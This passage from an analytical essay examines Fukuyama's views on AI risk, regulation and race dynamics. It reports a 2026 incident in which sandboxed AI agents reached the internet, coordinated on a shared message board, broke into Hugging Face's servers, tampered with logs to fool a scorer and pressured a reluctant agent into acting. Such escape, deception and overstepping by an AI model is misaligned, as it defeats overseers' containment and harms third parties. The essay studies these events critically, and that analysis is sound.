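Fukuyama also doubts that a superintelligence would understand politics very well. Walker asked him to imagine that Sam Altman had privately shown him one and he had asked it for a better political order than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it unlikely to get the answer right. He said mathematically minded people often misunderstand this because political intelligence is "completely contextual". Things that are doable in China are not doable in India, and some Indian states can get away with things that others can't. The best leaders have also had experiences that help them empathise with people and see where others' thinking will go wrong. He thought a computer would find it very difficult to extract all this from its environment and weigh it properly, though it might get somewhere by trial and error, which is how he thinks political systems develop anyway.

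Some of this is a problem of information, which machines are good at collecting. They can read a city's newspapers, court records and council minutes, and talk to its residents. Hayek's point about local knowledge helps Fukuyama here, because much of what matters in a city is never written down. But inventing a better political order is about the hardest political task there is, whereas swindling someone only requires understanding that person. Fukuyama himself worried in 2023 that AI could keep adjusting its manipulation as people caught on, which is a low sort of political skill. His remarks to Walker are a good reason to distrust a constitution written by a machine, but a much weaker reason to think a machine couldn't talk a technician into giving it a password.

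### If it can't build a waterworks, can it seize the world?

Fukuyama doesn't apply the essay to extinction, so what follows is inference. A machine that can't get a water system past a union and a gang seems unlikely to defeat every government on Earth. It would need factories and suppliers, its experiments would take time and sometimes fail, and people might notice. This is a serious objection to scenarios in which a very clever machine becomes all-powerful within days. It is weaker against slower scenarios, because a machine delayed for twenty years could still succeed.

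The main problem with the inference is that destroying things usually takes less cooperation than building them. Suppose a water project needs ten groups to agree, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. All ten will agree only about 11 per cent of the time. But an attacker who faces ten independent defences, each with a 20 per cent chance of failing, and needs only one to fail will succeed about 89 per cent of the time. Political disagreements that could stop an AI from building a water project can also slow or stop a government's efforts to protect one. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act.

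Killing everyone is much harder than breaking something, however, because the attack has to reach every person. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried in the 1990s to make weapons for mass killing. Its biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. That record supports Fukuyama's point about trial and error. An engineered disease is the most worrying exception because it would spread without anyone's help, and Fukuyama told Fasting in 2023 that a gene-editing laboratory can be very small. A superintelligence might avoid the cult's mistakes, but it would still need people or robots to do the physical work.

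An AI with money might hire people to act for it. They could be armed men who work for money, like the water mafias, or respectable contractors who never learn what the job is for. People can also turn great wealth into political power. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI promises higher productivity but also threatens to concentrate global power and undermine vital political institutions.

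Or people may give AI the power that its intelligence alone doesn't bring, as Fukuyama had predicted a few months before the essay. He doesn't connect the two arguments, but they fit together, since a machine whose intelligence brings it no authority has to get authority some other way. A city might spend twenty years on its waterworks, buying off the union and facing down the gangs, and then put an AI in charge, giving it control of the water without its having to overcome any of that opposition.

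## Nearer harms, the events of 2026 and the case for a slowdown

Fukuyama's June 2025 essay listed two kinds of danger from AI. The first was people deliberately using AI to do harm, which he said was already happening. His examples were faked video, bank fraud, attacks on infrastructure and a general loss of trust in institutions. The second was the existential threat, which he called real. He made a podcast from the essay a month later, and its description mentions only the existential threat.

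### Does one danger distract from the other?

Fukuyama seems to order his list by how soon each harm would come rather than by how large it would be. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people within ten years, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, about two-thirds of the number who die on the world's roads. Anyone who believes this figure should rank extinction very high today, however many people are losing money to fraud. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is 80 deaths a year, and fighting fraud looks like a better use of a government's time. Fukuyama is not known to have given a probability, so we can't tell from his list which danger he thinks deserves more effort.

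Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from more ordinary harms. Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe such warnings will miss real risks, like economic or social upheaval. Fukuyama is not known to have argued this, or to have made the opposite complaint that worries about deepfakes distract from the risk of extinction.

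Whether addressing nearer harms competes with addressing the risk to humanity depends largely on the remedy. The certification of digital files that Fukuyama favoured in 2023 would do nothing about an AI system that had escaped its developer. Better computer security would help against both that system and a human criminal using AI.

Fukuyama also worries about inequality, which he called "the greatest fear" in an Aarhus University interview (*Fukuyama*, 2026). He was answering a question about jobs and democratic institutions, so he wasn't ranking inequality above extinction. He recommended waiting to see what AI does to service jobs, since it might help workers rather than replace them, and added, "We simply don't know." Waiting is reasonable for jobs because a government can still tax the winners and support the losers later, but it is a much worse policy for a danger that might leave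 nobody to correct the mistake.

### The September 2026 essay

In September 2026 Fukuyama wrote about two groups he calls accelerationists, who expect fast AI progress to bring great abundance, and doomers, who expect disaster, up to extinction. He said that within a few months he had become more sceptical of the accelerationists and more open to some of the doomers' scenarios. He thought regulation and a negotiated slowdown were increasingly necessary.

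A repost of the essay is titled "Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk", which overstates the change. Fifteen months earlier he had already called the existential threat real, and in October 2025 he had attacked the accelerationists' growth forecasts. He had become more open to some scenarios, but was still far from Yudkowsky's view that extinction is the obvious result. His policy views changed more. In 2023 he had said that rivalry with China meant nobody could risk holding back, and now he wanted the rivals to negotiate. He is not known to have revised this position since. His 1 December interview with Michael Feinberg, *Philosophy in the Real World, with Frank Fukuyama*, was about his new memoir and his influence on Cold War policy.

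Fukuyama's doubts about what intelligence can achieve count against both groups, since both expect AI to become enormously powerful. His move away from one and towards the other can still be consistent if he thinks AI will be better at breaking things than at building them. The two events he cites, Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack on the company Hugging Face, both involve breaking into computers.

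### Mythos

Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release in April 2026 because the model was so good at cyberattacks. He quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. That is alarming, but Miotti campaigns for a ban, and he doesn't say how much access the model started with or how much people helped it.

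Miotti reports that the Trump administration responded by setting up voluntary pre-release reviews of AI models. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and the company had to disable both. The interruption to Fable was temporary, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed a later version in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026).

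On this account, Mythos is mainly evidence about misuse. The worry was what attackers could do with the model, so it belongs with the fraud and infrastructure attacks on Fukuyama's 2025 list. Mythos is not evidence about whether an AI would attack anyone on its own initiative. It does count slightly against his view that competition makes restraint nearly impossible, because a leading company held back its product, although a weaker version came out within three months.

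### The Hugging Face incident

The second event is much closer to what the doomers describe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. An agent had to find a hidden answer by exploiting a weakness in a program. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the most the models could do.

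The company published a detailed account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident began in May, during training, when an agent left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents turned the service into a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. In early July their activity crashed the service. Staff rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the message board, but the agents had made a new one by 8 July. They then used login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown security flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

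Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The agents had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the next day the company connected its own agents to the intrusion.

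Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident independently. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs in the process.

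Breaking into another company's systems didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how an agent found its answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

Fukuyama described the agents as covering their tracks. This is broadly accurate, although the log tampering Greenblatt describes was part of an attempt to fool an automatic scorer. Hiding from security staff would be more worrying, and an agent that can fool a scorer may well be able to do that too.

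The incident matches Fukuyama's theory of delegation in some ways. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this would be unauthorised harm. Another agent, which had no authority to order it, wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and ran the code.

OpenAI itself had an information problem similar to the one Fukuyama describes, in which a lieutenant knows things the general doesn't. One team had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people in charge of the July response didn't realise what was going on.

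In another way, the incident fits his theory badly. He expects people to give machines too much authority, but OpenAI had tried to keep these agents off the internet, and they got access anyway. That is closer to the standard argument about power-seeking machines than to his own.

### How much this tells us about extinction

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for a rather narrow goal. These agents gathered resources and got around people much as Bostrom predicts a machine would if its only goal were to calculate digits of pi. So the narrow goal may not be reassuring, even though an AI that pursues only a good score has no aim of killing anybody.

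The August account makes the narrow goal even less reassuring. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating or hiding information became useful for that. This is more or less what instrumental convergence predicts, though the reader offers it as a less dramatic explanation.

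Some agents behaved well. One saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This is evidence that training can give AI systems useful scruples, but an attack needs only a few participants. If each of 1,200 agents had a 99 per cent chance of refusing, and each decided independently, about 12 would still take part, and the chance that all of them refused would be less than 1 in 100,000. Agents that can persuade hesitant others to join make the problem worse.

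The best evidence for the sceptics is that fairly ordinary precautions might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning that would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. Safeguards are only partly reassuring if staff can forget to use them, especially if the companies' most capable models are the ones they test internally.

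The problem extended beyond one company. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) noted in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the preceding weeks.

The incident is good evidence that AI agents can escape a developer's control but weak evidence that they could kill everyone. It took place inside computers, where an agent doesn't have to deal with the unions, suppliers and stuck bolts that Fukuyama had written about. The agents were also clumsy. They got in each other's way, misunderstood the test and attracted attention by crashing a service.

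OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Planned Obsolescence article, by one of the independent investigators, adds that it might be the last one we get. That seems too pessimistic about the next few models, since so many containment failures came to light in one summer, but it becomes more plausible if later models get better at hiding what they do.

### The sceptics in autumn 2026

Jerry Kaplan discussed the rogue agents with Lehmann in October and was unmoved. A sceptic like him can accept every fact in OpenAI's account and say that the company told its software to break into systems, switched off the safety features and was surprised when it broke into the wrong one. On this view, the remedy is better engineering and legal liability for careless companies.

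This is the best sceptical reply to the incident, and much of it is right. But OpenAI had also, in effect, told the agents where to stop by isolating them. Some of them recognised that the attack was unauthorised and carried on. Better engineering will have to deal with systems that look for ways around it.

A commenter at Persuasion asked for a detailed account of how AI would eliminate humanity and what its motive would be. The motive is now easier to explain, since agents did serious harm for a test score. But there is still no account of how AI would do it, and the two events Fukuyama cites don't show how it could.

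Other sceptics think the main problem is the public mood. In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) compares fear of AI with fear of the pandemic. The comparison is useful as a warning about what frightened governments may do, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because Covid killed millions of people. Neither Lind nor Albergotti is known to have been answering Fukuyama, whereas Kaplan replied directly to his June 2025 essay.

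### Regulating what companies do in private

Fukuyama wants regulation, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that it should cover the models companies use internally as well as those they release. The administration's reviews take place before a company releases a model. They would not have caught the model mainly responsible for the break-in, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient, and called for compulsory reporting of incidents, powers to investigate them and more visibility into how companies use AI internally.

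Regulating AI would raise the delegation problem Fukuyama describes. Congress can't judge which training runs are dangerous, so it would have to leave that to officials who know more than it does, and then make sure they don't serve the companies' interests or their own. Those officials may in turn want to hand work to AI. LawAI has discussed a rule that would take effect only once an automated system could identify the models the rule covered, with error rates of no more than 1 per cent. That could make regulation cheap, but someone would still have to check the system's work.

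OpenAI is already moving in this direction. For its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. Fukuyama once wondered why people couldn't simply press the off switch, and OpenAI now expects that they may be too slow. Letting a machine stop other machines is probably one of the safer kinds of delegation, because a mistaken shutdown usually causes only a delay.

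### A slowdown or a ban?

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote the June 2026 call for a treaty banning superintelligence that people sometimes credit to Fukuyama. It appeared in Persuasion, which ControlAI advertised as "the home of Francis Fukuyama's column", and this may explain some of the confusion. Fukuyama shared the article, which is not the same as proposing the treaty.

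Miotti and Fukuyama have a good deal in common. Miotti calls superintelligence "the ultimate principal-agent problem", a phrase Fukuyama could easily have used. But Miotti sees no technical way to control superintelligence, so he wants governments to prohibit it altogether and use sanctions and export controls against anyone who tries to build it. A negotiated slowdown is more modest. It would give researchers and governments time, and leave open whether anyone should build superintelligence later.

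Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in building a technology that could overpower every government. Whether this is true depends on how large the risk is.

Suppose two countries can each race to develop AI or hold back. If one gets ahead, it gains 10 and the other loses 10, while a catastrophe would make each lose 1,000. Each country that races adds half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, which adds 5 to each country's expected loss. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, because gaining a lead or avoiding defeat is worth 10. If both race, each has an expected loss of 10, but if both held back, neither would lose anything. To hold back together, they need an agreement and a way to detect cheating.

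If each racer instead raises the risk by two percentage points, racing adds an expected loss of 20, and each country does better by holding back even if the other races. Miotti's claim holds in this case but not in the first. Governments that think the risk is modest will therefore need the kind of negotiation Fukuyama wants, while governments that share Miotti's fears might stop on their own.

Cheating would be fairly hard at present. Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that a single Dutch company builds. Large data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. For now, advanced AI, like a nuclear plant, is easier to monitor than the gene-editing laboratories that worried Fukuyama in 2023. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to change that, perhaps within a few years, so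 an agreement that takes ten years to negotiate may come too late to be enforced.

OpenAI has already tried slowing down on its own. After the incident, it paused some of its training to improve security, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in August. It said this had caused significant cost and delay. By November it had nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz reviewed in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). A company can pause briefly for its own reasons, but a longer pause gets more expensive each month its rivals keep going.

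### Emergency powers and democracy

Controlling AI could damage liberal democracy, which Fukuyama has spent most of his career defending. A reader of "We Need an AI Regulator", a 2026 essay in Persuasion, saw this as ironic. If democracies respond to AI with central licensing, secret security decisions and emergency orders, they may come to govern like the authoritarian states they compete with. The reader called this a strange ending for history, with governments of every kind caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

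The treatment of Anthropic gives this worry some support, because a government that can use export controls to force a company to switch off its main products can use the same power against a company it dislikes. Another reader feared nearly the opposite, that private interests had captured the American government so completely that it wouldn't protect the public at all. Both fears could be justified, since a captured government may be lenient with its friends and harsh with everyone else.

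After a disaster, a president is likely to take whatever powers are available, and few people will object. A legislature that acts earlier can define the powers narrowly, require public reasons and let companies appeal to the courts. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI recommend something like this, which they call "radical optionality". They want governments to build the necessary institutions, sources of information and legal authority quickly, while avoiding heavy regulation for now. They expect the work to take years, so a country that waits for proof of the danger may have only emergency powers to use against it.
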